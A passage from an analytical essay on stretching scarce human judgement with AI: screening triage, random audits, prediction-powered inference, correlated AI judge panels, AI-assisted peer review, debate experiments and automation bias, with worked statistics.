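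The trial tested triage and the marks on suspicious areas together, so it can't separate their effects. Triage must account for most of the reduction in readings. The marks probably account for most of the extra cancers found, because triage alone removed the second reader from most examinations.

*Performance across different versions* shows that this kind of triage is weakest on interval cancers. In past examinations, the version of the program that MASAI used gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers, so more than half of the interval cancers would have had a single reader under MASAI's rule. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening but did no better on interval cancers. An automated screen can therefore get much better at flagging the faults people already catch without getting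 better at flagging the ones they miss.

MASAI protected against this by having a radiologist read every examination and using the AI score only to decide whether a second radiologist would read it too. This is much safer than showing people 100 items out of 10,000, but it can't reduce the work by more than about half.

Some Swedish regions have adopted the method, according to Lund University. In November 2026, England announced a larger trial of nearly 700,000 women over three years, as CNA reported in *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

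The results may not carry over to an open crowd. A hospital assigns work to its radiologists, so it can move the time saved on one mammogram to another, but volunteers on X choose what to rate and may leave. Spammers will also alter their posts to get a low score, which patients don't do with their mammograms. Finally, hospitals discover many of the missed cancers within two years, but a site may never find out that a note it kept hidden was right.

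The second judgement also has a different purpose in the two settings. Two radiologists look for the same thing, so the second adds little when the risk is low. Under a bridging rule, the second judge has to be somebody who usually disagrees with the first. Skipping the second judgement would save time, but the verdict would no longer show agreement across camps.

### Auditing what the screen lets through

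To find out what a screen misses, people have to check some of the items it would have let through. In a random audit, they choose these items at random and examine them carefully.

If a share x of the items are faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − x)^n. When x is 1% and n is 300, that chance is 4.9%. So if auditors find no faults in 300 randomly chosen items, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the items are faulty. More generally, if they find no faults in n items, the 95% upper limit on the share that is faulty is about 3 / n. If they find one fault in 300 items, the limit is 1.6%, and if they find three, it is 2.6%.

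Checking 300 items is about as informative when there are ten million items in total as when there are ten thousand. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models the work of verifying AI output, or of learning how far to trust the AI, as growing in proportion to the amount of output. That is true if people have to find every fault, but an audit of a fixed size is enough if they only need to know how common faults are.

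A low error rate can still mean a lot of errors. If a site accepts 40,000 items a month, a limit of 1% allows up to 400 faulty ones, and the audit doesn't show which they are. Audits also take much longer when even rare faults are dangerous. At half an hour per item, 300 checks take 150 hours, but showing that fewer than one item in 1,000 is faulty takes about 3,000 checks and 1,500 hours. Auditors can also miss faults. If they overlook 30% of them, as the people searching for rare tools in cluttered pictures did, finding no faults in 300 items puts the limit at 1.4% instead of 1%.

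Even a very good screen needs some random checks, because people otherwise see only what the screen selects. Lykouris and Weng call this problem selective sampling. Their AI learns from human verdicts, so it can't learn from its mistakes on posts that nobody reviews.

Suppose a screen passes 9,900 of 10,000 items a day without review, and 5% of those have a new kind of fault that the screen rates as safe. If all 100 daily checks go to the items with the highest scores, nobody will see any of the roughly 500 new faults each day, and they won't appear in the site's records. If ten of the checks go to random items instead, people have a 40% chance of finding at least one new fault on the first day and a 92% chance within five days. If people normally find 22 useful items per 100 checks using the screen, this change means they find at most about two fewer a day.

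Lykouris and Weng think it is wasteful to reserve a fixed part of people's time for such checks, because the number of posts varies. Their method requests extra reviews for types of post that the AI can't yet classify confidently, and lets only one such post wait at a time. The AI should learn more from each review this way, as long as each type of post stays as harmful as it was. The method works less well against someone who disguises a harmful post as a type that the AI already classifies as safe. Random checks don't depend on the AI's confidence, and submitters can't influence which posts get them.

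### Using one verdict many times

People can also save judgements by applying one verdict to many similar items. If 1,000 posts contain the same false claim, ten people can each judge the claim once, which takes 10 judgements instead of 10,000. You recommends publishing the results of checks in a form that others can easily reuse. This makes each check more valuable, although it doesn't increase the number people can make.

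A mistake in a reused verdict affects every item that shares it. If a panel is right 92% of the time and 1,000 posts make the same claim, judging each post separately will produce about 80 errors, while a single shared verdict has an 8% chance of being wrong for all 1,000. A verdict that many items will share therefore justifies more work. Even 100 judgements on the claim would be only one for every ten posts.

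Software also has to recognise which items are the same. If it misses a match, people waste some time judging the same claim again. A false match is worse because it applies a verdict about one item to a different one. For example, one post may repeat a rumour while another quotes it in nearly the same words to refute it. A real photograph can mislead under one caption but not under another.

Even if the software rarely makes a false match, false matches can be a large share of the labels it adds. Suppose a site receives a million posts a day, of which 1,000 repeat a claim that people have already judged. If the software finds all of those and wrongly matches one in 10,000 of the others, it makes about 100 false matches, so about 9% of its labels are wrong. An audit should therefore sample the labelled posts rather than all posts, because the error rate among all posts would be only 0.01%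 and would look negligible.

Verdicts can also go out of date. A note that correctly says no deal exists becomes wrong when the parties sign one, so a system that reuses verdicts has to let people reopen them.

### Checks that need no judge

Some checks need no human judgement. A software test runs a program and compares the result with the expected one. A proof checker checks that each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language follows from earlier ones. Running it on more computers lets it check more proofs, and its accuracy doesn't fall as the workload grows.

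Liang divides the human work on an AI's task into specifying what is wanted, verifying the output, correcting it, and breaking the task into pieces. Tests and formal proofs can remove nearly all the verifying but not the specifying, because somebody has to decide what to test or prove. A test covers only the cases that somebody thought to include, whereas a proof covers every case of its statement.

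In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) describes them as 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems. Refereeing every manuscript once would take about 3,600 hours at five hours each, and many difficult proofs would need far more than five hours.

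OpenAI also published proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The Xena Project, which promotes such mathematics, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers have checkable proof code. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found a complete Lean proof for 42% of the results. Nobody has to search the arguments in roughly 325 of the papers for a false step, but the other 400 or so still need readers who can follow the mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within four days of the release, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

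Even with a Lean proof, people have to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had yet confirmed this for OpenAI's proofs four days after the release. The two can differ in subtle ways. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a paper may have a different meaning. And if a statement's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, so the checker will accept a proof even though the theorem is worthless.

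Checking the statement usually takes much less time than checking the proof, since a one-page theorem can have a 100-page proof. The reader still needs to know the field and examine every definition the statement relies on. Once experts have agreed on a formal version of a famous problem, people can reuse it for every later attempt to solve the problem.

A proof checker cannot determine whether a result matters. For a famous problem, mathematicians had already decided that a solution would matter before the AI started work. Leech and colleagues report that the release includes apparent proofs of 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI models compiled that ranking. They rate at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

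Most of the results have no such reputation. For about 100 of the 372 problems, the AI solved only special cases, so people have to decide whether each case is interesting in its own right. Mathematicians also need to understand a proof before they can use its ideas elsewhere. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised better citations and clearer explanations in future releases, which would reduce the time each reader needs.

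## Stretching a few human judgements with many model judgements

A random audit estimates how common faults are using only the items that people checked. An AI model can judge all the other items, but it may be wrong more often in one direction than the other. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), combines human and model judgements. The model judges every item, people judge a random sample, and the differences between their judgements on that sample are used to correct the model's average.

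### Correcting the model's average

To estimate an error rate, count a judgement as 1 if it finds a fault and 0 if it doesn't. People check n items chosen at random, and the model judges those items and N others. The estimate is

(model's average over the N items) + (average of human − model over the n items)

Suppose a site accepted 10,400 notes last month. People check 400 of them at random and find that 32, or 8%, are faulty. The model flags 46 of the same 400, or 11.5%, so it overstates the error rate by 3.5 percentage points. It also flags 12% of the other 10,000 notes, and subtracting 3.5 points gives an estimate of 8.5%. This is slightly above the 8% that people found because the model flagged a smaller share of the sample than of the other notes, which suggests that the sample had a lower error rate.

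The correction works no matter how biased the model is, but only if the sample is random. Volunteers on X choose which notes to rate, so their ratings wouldn't qualify unless X assigned them some notes at random.

The variance of the estimate, which determines its margin of error, is

Var(model) / N + Var(human − model) / n

With enough model judgements, the part divided by N almost disappears. The part divided by n shrinks only if people judge more items or the model matches them more closely. With a poor model, the estimate can be less precise than the plain average of the human judgements.

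To prevent this, statisticians multiply every model judgement in the formula by a weight, λ. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the best weight as

λ = Cov(human, model) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(model))

If the model's judgements are unrelated to people's, λ is zero and the estimate ignores the model. With the best weight and unlimited model judgements, each human judgement is worth

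1 / (1 − ρ²)

ordinary ones, where ρ is the correlation between human and model judgements. A correlation of 0.7 gives 1 / (1 − 0.49), or about two. A correlation of 0.5 gives only 1.3, while 0.9 gives 5.3.

In the example, suppose that 28 of the model's 46 flags were right and it missed four faults. The correlation is then 0.7, the best weight is 0.57 and the estimate becomes 8.3%. The margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for human judgements alone. Without the model, people would have to check about 760 notes instead of 400 to get the same precision.

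Model judgements can be badly misleading without a human sample to correct them. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, compared translation systems using human scores, scores from an AI judge, or both. When they used the AI judge alone, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. The intervals were narrow because there were many AI scores, but they were often centred too far from the true difference. When they used human scores to correct the AI scores, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those based on human scores alone.

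### Why a weaker judge can at best halve the work

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how much an AI judge can reduce the need for human labels. Suppose the judge evaluates another model's answers, and its verdicts are right no more often than those answers are. If people check a random sample, no unbiased correction of the verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives.

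A judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most double the value of each human label, because it makes at least as many mistakes as the model does. Suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. At best, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers, and its own 100 mistakes are all rejections of right ones. Half its rejections are then false, and each human label combined with the judge's verdicts is worth 1.8 labels used without them. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, each label is worth only 1.25. As the model's answers become more accurate, the best case approaches two.

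A model that often agrees with people won't necessarily reduce the number of human judgements needed. If 90% of answers are right, a program that approves a random 90% of all answers will be correct 82% of the time and have no overall bias, but its verdicts won't help identify which answers are right.

The limit loosens when judging is easier than doing the task. Dorner and colleagues show that each human label can be worth up to 2/ε labels if the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model it evaluates. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes could make each label worth up to 20. Such a judge is hardest to find for the newest models, because they may be better than any model available to judge them.

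In tests by Dorner and colleagues, the best possible gain usually stayed below a factor of two, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it evaluated. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports even smaller gains with newer models. Its tests used questions with known answers in place of human labels, and a different correction, based on how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers. Using a judge reduced the number of labels needed in only six of 56 judge-model pairings on one set of questions, and in none on another. In the best pairing, each label was worth 1.45 labels used without a judge.

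Their results also show that using a judge that is usually right can increase the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting its errors would have taken four times as many human labels as checking a random sample of the answers directly. This can happen because the correction has no weight that reduces the influence of a poor judge.

### Ways round the limit

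The limit applies when people check items at random and nobody has other information about them. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) used earlier models' results on the same questions to predict how a new model would do, and repeatedly chose the most informative question to ask next. They needed up to five times fewer questions than with random sampling and other standard methods. This works for a fixed set of test questions, but a site that receives new submissions every day has no earlier results for them. It may still have useful records of the people who submitted them.

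Any site can use model scores to choose which items people check. It can sort items into ten groups by score, have people check the same share of each group, and average the human results weighted by group size. This represents each group in proportion to its size, and the result needs no correction from the model. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found that adding a correction to this method reduced the mean squared error by only another 1 to 5% in their main tests on human preferences. The grouping had already captured most of the benefit of the scores, so a site can't add together the reductions in human checking that each method would give alone.

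Choi and colleagues grouped answers this way, using GPT-5.5's own confidence in them. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimate of the model's accuracy was 2.5 percentage points. A plain random sample of the same size would have had an error of about 2.8 points, and would have needed about 50 more labels to match the grouped sample. When they took the same number of labels from every group regardless of its size, the error rose to 4.6 points.

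Having people check more of the items the model seems unsure about is riskier than having them check items chosen at random. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of item where AI ratings predict human ratings poorly. This helps if the designers know which kinds those are. But *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) describes a case with survey data in which choosing items by the model's uncertainty gave less precise results than choosing them at random.

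Such methods are especially unreliable when faults are rare. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on 142,404 card transactions, of which only 223 were fraudulent. The model had given 39 of the frauds less than a 1% probability of being fraudulent, so the methods seldom chose them for checking. With about 3,560 labels, the methods' 95% confidence intervals contained the true fraud rate only 63 to 82% of the time, compared with 92% when the transactions to be checked were chosen at random. A sample that includes none of these hidden frauds makes the estimated fraud rate too low and its confidence interval too narrow. A software project looking for rare malicious changes would face the same problem.

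### An average is not a verdict

Prediction-powered inference estimates averages, but fact-checkers, peer reviewers and courts have to decide individual cases. In the example of the 10,400 notes, the method estimates that about 8.3% are faulty but doesn't identify which ones. Of the 46 notes the model flagged in the sample, 18 were sound. At that rate, removing all 1,200 flagged notes among the other 10,000 would remove about 470 sound notes and leave about 100 faulty ones on display.

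The correction can't fix this, because it adjusts the total without changing the judgement on any one note. Wrong removals could also mostly affect one political side without making the estimated average less accurate. Similarly, measuring a conference's overall error rate well doesn't help an author whose paper was wrongly rejected.

Some decisions need only an average. To set an AI writer's quota, for instance, X could estimate the writer's hit rate from a random sample of its notes and a model's predictions for the rest. A site can use the same method to compare two AI writers, or to find out whether its verdicts are getting worse. Gao and colleagues found that comparing two systems on the same items usually helps. Using separate items for each system raised the variance of the human comparison by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset.

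The human sample also has to stay up to date. Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge's bias can differ greatly from one evaluated model to the next, so people need to measure it again for each model. For the same reason, a correction based on last month's submissions may be wrong once people start using a new AI writer or a new kind of rumour appears.

### Panels of AI judges

A panel of several AI judges might be reliable enough for individual verdicts when one judge isn't, but AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

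Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 pairs of sentences, 100 people had already answered the same question, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula for correlated judges given earlier, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model, at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the majority vote by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

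Larger panels hardly help. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses AI to label products for online shops, combined 21 judges made from various models and prompts, and they were equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt. The panel still outperformed each of its members. Kohli's panels may have done worse because the majority can outvote one judge that is much better than the others.

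Better ways of combining the votes don't solve the problem either. Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method and weights based on each model's accuracy. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

Shared errors also make unanimous verdicts less trustworthy. Kohli's nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. If a site accepted an AI panel's unanimous verdicts and sent people only the disputed items, nobody would see those mistakes. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence for this reason.

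Developers can reduce the overlap by choosing judges that differ from one another. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two of them with weaker models that made different mistakes. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The true gains may be even smaller, because the study used the same items to choose the panels and to test them.

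### Minority views

A panel of models can predict the majority's answer but still misrepresent how opinion is divided. Li, Yu and Li also compared the answers of 32 models with those of 100 people per item. On three sets of language questions, the models' answers matched the spread of people's answers about as well as the answers of two to four randomly chosen people did. Adding more models of the same kind would make the panel equivalent to four people at most. For judging whether online comments were toxic, the 32 models were equivalent to only 1.5 people, so asking two people at random would usually give a better idea of the range of opinion.

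On the language questions, each model gave only one answer per item. A model might do better if researchers asked it to estimate what share of people would choose each answer, or how people with particular views would respond. Still, the result is a reason not to substitute a count of models' votes for a survey. This matters most for a bridging rule, which depends on who disagrees as well as on what most people think.

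### Simulated raters and voters

Some designs predict what particular kinds of people would say, as with the simulated ratings proposed for training AI writers on Community Notes. X could go further and let predicted ratings decide which notes to display. Its predictions don't yet look good enough for that, since most notes that pass the Community Writer's automatic screens still don't reach Helpful status.

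A project that makes decisions by token vote could similarly predict the votes of holders who don't take part. Suppose 10,000 holders have one vote each, and 4,900 support a proposal while 5,100 oppose it. A model wrongly predicts the votes of 5% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents. It predicts about 92% of the votes correctly, but it predicts 5,165 votes in favour, so the proposal passes even though most holders oppose it.

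Real votes may not correct this bias, because people choose whether to vote and so voters aren't a random sample of all holders. If the model predicts the views of active members well but those of people who rarely vote poorly, comparing its predictions with the votes cast will overstate its accuracy. The project could instead ask a random sample of holders and use prediction-powered inference to estimate overall support, though that would be an opinion poll rather than a vote.

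Correctly predicting that someone would consent does not replace their consent. A surgeon who knows that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask, because the patient has the right to decide and may refuse for any reason. Voting likewise lets people use a power that belongs to them. They can change their minds after hearing an argument, or vote against a proposal they like because they distrust the people behind it. If the project acts on predictions instead, holders lose that power even when every prediction is right.

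One reply is that people often let others decide for them. A token holder could authorise a program to vote on routine spending, and could still see each vote before it counts and withdraw the authority at any time. The holder would have consented to the arrangement, though not to each decision. The arrangement is much easier to defend for small, familiar payments than for a change to the voting rules that the holder never considered when authorising the program. The holder's consent also doesn't authorise anyone to predict the votes of people who never agreed to take part.

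## AI that helps a person judge

A site can have AI do some of the work that comes before a vote and leave the vote itself to people, instead of predicting how they would vote. The time saved and the effect on accuracy depend on which part of the work the AI does.

### Five kinds of help

Suppose a careful judgement takes six minutes. The judge spends one minute reading the submission, two finding sources, one and a half reading them, one weighing the evidence, and half a minute recording the verdict. The table lists five kinds of help, starting with the one that leaves the judge the most to decide.

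| Help | Time it can save | Work left for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Finding evidence | Searching | Reading the evidence and deciding what it shows |
| Summarising | Much of the reading | Checking that the summary is fair |
| Pointing out flaws | Looking for faults | Checking each alleged fault and looking for others |
| Arguing both sides | Thinking of objections | Reading both cases and choosing between them |
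| Recommending a verdict | Nearly everything | Deciding whether to trust the recommendation |

An assistant that finds sources instantly saves a judge two of the six minutes spent on each item, so the judge can handle 15 items an hour instead of 10. To double the judge's speed, it would also have to take over some of the reading or weighing. If submissions keep growing, doubling the judge's speed would delay an overload only for a limited time, just as doubling the number of judges would. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, cutting it by 95% would postpone an overload by only 11.4 years.

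*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of helping paid raters at Google DeepMind judge whether sentences written by Google's AI model, Gemini, were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while a person working alone judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of raters did about 11 percentage points better. The researchers therefore looked for the best way to help people with those sentences.

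One group of raters worked unaided, and nine other groups saw different parts of the AI's output. The only kind of help that significantly raised accuracy was a list of search results with quotations from the sources, without the AI's reasoning or verdict. Raters with this evidence were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters, and they did no worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right but did clearly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than that of unaided raters.

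The evidence doesn't seem to have saved much time. Raters given the evidence judged about 15 sentences an hour, compared with an average of 14 across all ten groups. The gain in accuracy also disappeared with practice. In a later round, the more experienced raters judged 82.7% of the full set of sentences correctly without help, and the evidence no longer helped them with the difficult ones. Seeing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence now made them significantly less accurate.

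### Two trials in peer review

At ICLR 2025, AI pointed out flaws in the reviews rather than in the papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly chose about half of 44,831 reviews to receive feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, the AI sent them private comments on vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the comments.

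Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison overstates the effect a little, because the AI sent no feedback on reviews that were already good. Reviewers revised at least 22% of all reviews assigned to the feedback group. Two researchers compared old and new versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new version 89% of the time, but the sample included only reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions.

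The feedback made reviews clearer, but nothing in the trial shows that it made decisions more accurate. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The feedback also gave reviewers more to do, which raised L in the inequality V × L ≤ C.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI wrote whole reviews for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Each of 22,977 papers received at least two human reviews and one AI review, which was labelled as AI-written and gave no score. The AI wrote all its reviews in less than a day, for under $1 a paper. Because every paper received an AI review, there was no control group to show whether decisions improved.

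The main evidence is 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members who chose to take part. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors, but they also thought AI reviews overemphasised minor issues more than human ones did. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

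Biswas and colleagues also had an AI model plant 783 errors in published papers. Their system caught 76% of the errors in technical correctness but only 45% of those about a paper's significance.

The AI reviews didn't replace any human reviewers, so they gave people more to read. If three people each spent ten minutes on every AI review, that would take about 11,500 hours in total. A conference could save time by replacing some human reviews with AI ones, but this trial didn't test how that would affect its decisions.

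### Critiques and debates

AI can also help people judge work that they couldn't easily check alone. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave 32 graduates exam questions that were too hard for most of them. On English reading questions, the graduates got 34% right on their own and took 22 minutes per question. When they compared two answers from an AI model instead, they got 67% right and took 17 minutes per question.

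That is a big improvement in speed and accuracy, but the AI alone was right 66% of the time, so people added almost nothing. On hard mathematics questions, the AI alone was right 63% of the time. People got 69% right by comparing two AI answers, 70% when they also had two AI critiques of those answers, and 66% with another round of critiques. Each test had only 64 questions, so chance could explain differences of this size.

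Debate between two AI systems rests on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent can expose it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* with 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. Participants judged claims about the disease before and after questioning either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser.

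The single adviser argued for a randomly chosen side, so it was wrong about half the time. People judged correctly about 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for the falsehood. If people reacted the same way to an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time, they would have judged correctly more often than they did with debate. The experiment therefore supports using debate to protect against an adviser that may be deceptive, but it doesn't show that debate is better than an ordinary, usually accurate assistant.

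Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger experiment with 507 people and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, on unfamiliar scientific topics. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again made no significant difference. But there were only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the debate could have produced much of the gain by making people doubt their false beliefs. After the experiment, people who had read a debate were nine percentage points more accurate than those who had questioned an adviser, but with roughly 100 people per condition, this gap could be due to chance.

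Debate also takes a lot of time. The sessions run by Rahman and colleagues lasted about 11 minutes per claim, which allows 33 judgements in six hours. Carro and colleagues used debates of up to 600 words, which take one to two minutes to read. At that length, the debates that Li and colleagues propose for Community Notes would take most or all of a volunteer's minute and a half per note. It would make more sense to save debates for important notes that are hard to check. Shorter debates may not work, since the raters in Jain and colleagues' experiments gained nothing from a debate with one turn per side. That debate was still long to read, though, and the AI had not been trained to argue both sides.

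### Pairs that do worse than the AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

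The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the pair outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. For example, in one set of experiments people identified birds with 81% accuracy and an AI program with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

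These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise with 420 papers on generative AI and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. People with AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, although the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused this. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples, so individual figures may contain errors. The overall pattern is more convincing because the earlier, largely separate set of studies also showed it.

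Jain and colleagues got more accurate verdicts by dividing the work between an AI and people. They accepted the AI's verdict on sentences where it was confident. For the other 280, which were 15% of the total, they used a majority vote of people who had search results and quotations. This approach was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. They chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

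When a person has to make the decision for the sake of accountability or legitimacy, it matters less that people helped by AI do worse than the AI alone. The more relevant comparison is then between people with and without help, and on average help makes them considerably more accurate.

### Automation bias

A person working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone by rejecting good advice, and worse than the person alone by accepting bad advice. Accepting bad advice, known as automation bias, seems to depend heavily on how much effort a correction takes. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while extracting greenhouse gas figures from company reports. They corrected the AI less often when correcting it took extra work. A site could therefore reduce the bias by making it as easy to reject a suggestion as to accept it. The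 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people in this experiment with a more favourable attitude to AI were less likely to correct it.

Overloaded judges may be especially vulnerable to an AI's influence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI help in pathology, found that time pressure increased the influence of the AI's advice on people's final judgements. More experienced participants relied on the advice less, although this may have led them to reject some good advice.

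Explanations give people something to check, but they can also make an AI's bad advice more persuasive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when it came with visual explanations.

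*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations in the form of citations. Forty-six doctors answered questions about skin conditions, saw an AI's answers with their sources, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

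Citations made doctors more willing to follow the AI, which helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong. When the AI was right and a doctor was wrong, the doctor switched to the right answer 77% of the time if a citation seemed to support it, and 34% if none did. When the AI was wrong and the doctor was right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. The doctors decided which answers had support, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been harder to recognise as wrong.

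These results help explain why the two meta-analyses differ on the effect of explanations. The 2024 one found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI did together, while the 2026 one linked them to larger improvements over people working alone. If explanations make people follow AI more, they will raise average accuracy when the AI is usually right, even if people also accept more of its mistakes.

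### More judgements, less independence

If all the judges on a panel use the same assistant, they may all accept the same mistakes. Suppose a site asks five people to spend six minutes each on every submission. An assistant that halves the time per judgement lets the site collect ten judgements in the same 30 minutes. If the unaided judges are independent, they count as five independent judges. By the earlier formula for correlated judges, the ten aided judges count as 10 / (1 + 9ρ), which is less than five if ρ is greater than 0.11.

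The assistant may also make each judge more accurate, which can outweigh the loss of independence. Suppose unaided judges are right 70% of the time, and aided judges copy the assistant half the time and otherwise decide alone. Suppose also that the site has eleven aided judges instead of ten, so that votes can't tie. The five unaided judges would reach the right verdict 84% of the time.

| Assistant is right | One aided judge is right | Effective number of judges, out of eleven | Majority of eleven is right |
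|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 72.5% | 3.3 | 79% |
| 85% | 77.5% | 3.9 | 87% |
| 90% | 80% | 4.6 | 91% |

The 75% assistant makes each judge more accurate but the panel less accurate, even though the panel has more than twice as many judges. The panel improves only if the assistant is right at least about 81% of the time. An experiment that tests judges one at a time would make the 75% assistant look like a success.

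### Ways to keep judgements independent

One safeguard is to have people judge before they see the advice. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study and the judges in both debate experiments did this, but they still changed some right answers to wrong ones. When the single adviser in Rahman and colleagues' experiment argued against a correct first answer, people abandoned it about half the time. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both improved on conventional resources, but people working with the AI again didn't reliably beat the AI alone.

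The assistant has not influenced the first answer, so a site could keep votes independent by counting only the first answers, and use disagreements with the AI to decide which items need another judge. However, each vote would take as long as it does without help.

Another possibility is to give each judge a different assistant. Eleven judges who share the 75% assistant in the example count as only 3.3 independent ones. Suppose their assistants were different but equally good, and the assistants' errors had a correlation of 0.34, as *SynthAVE* found for AI judges from different model families. The eleven would then count as about six, slightly more than the five unaided judges.

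None of the experiments described here tested how giving people different assistants affects the errors they share. The nearest evidence comes from Carro and colleagues' panels of AI judges. When seven judges built from a mix of models discussed a question, their accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. When the seven judges were copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, which could be due to chance. People might respond differently from AI judges, and they would still share some errors if their assistants relied on the same sources.

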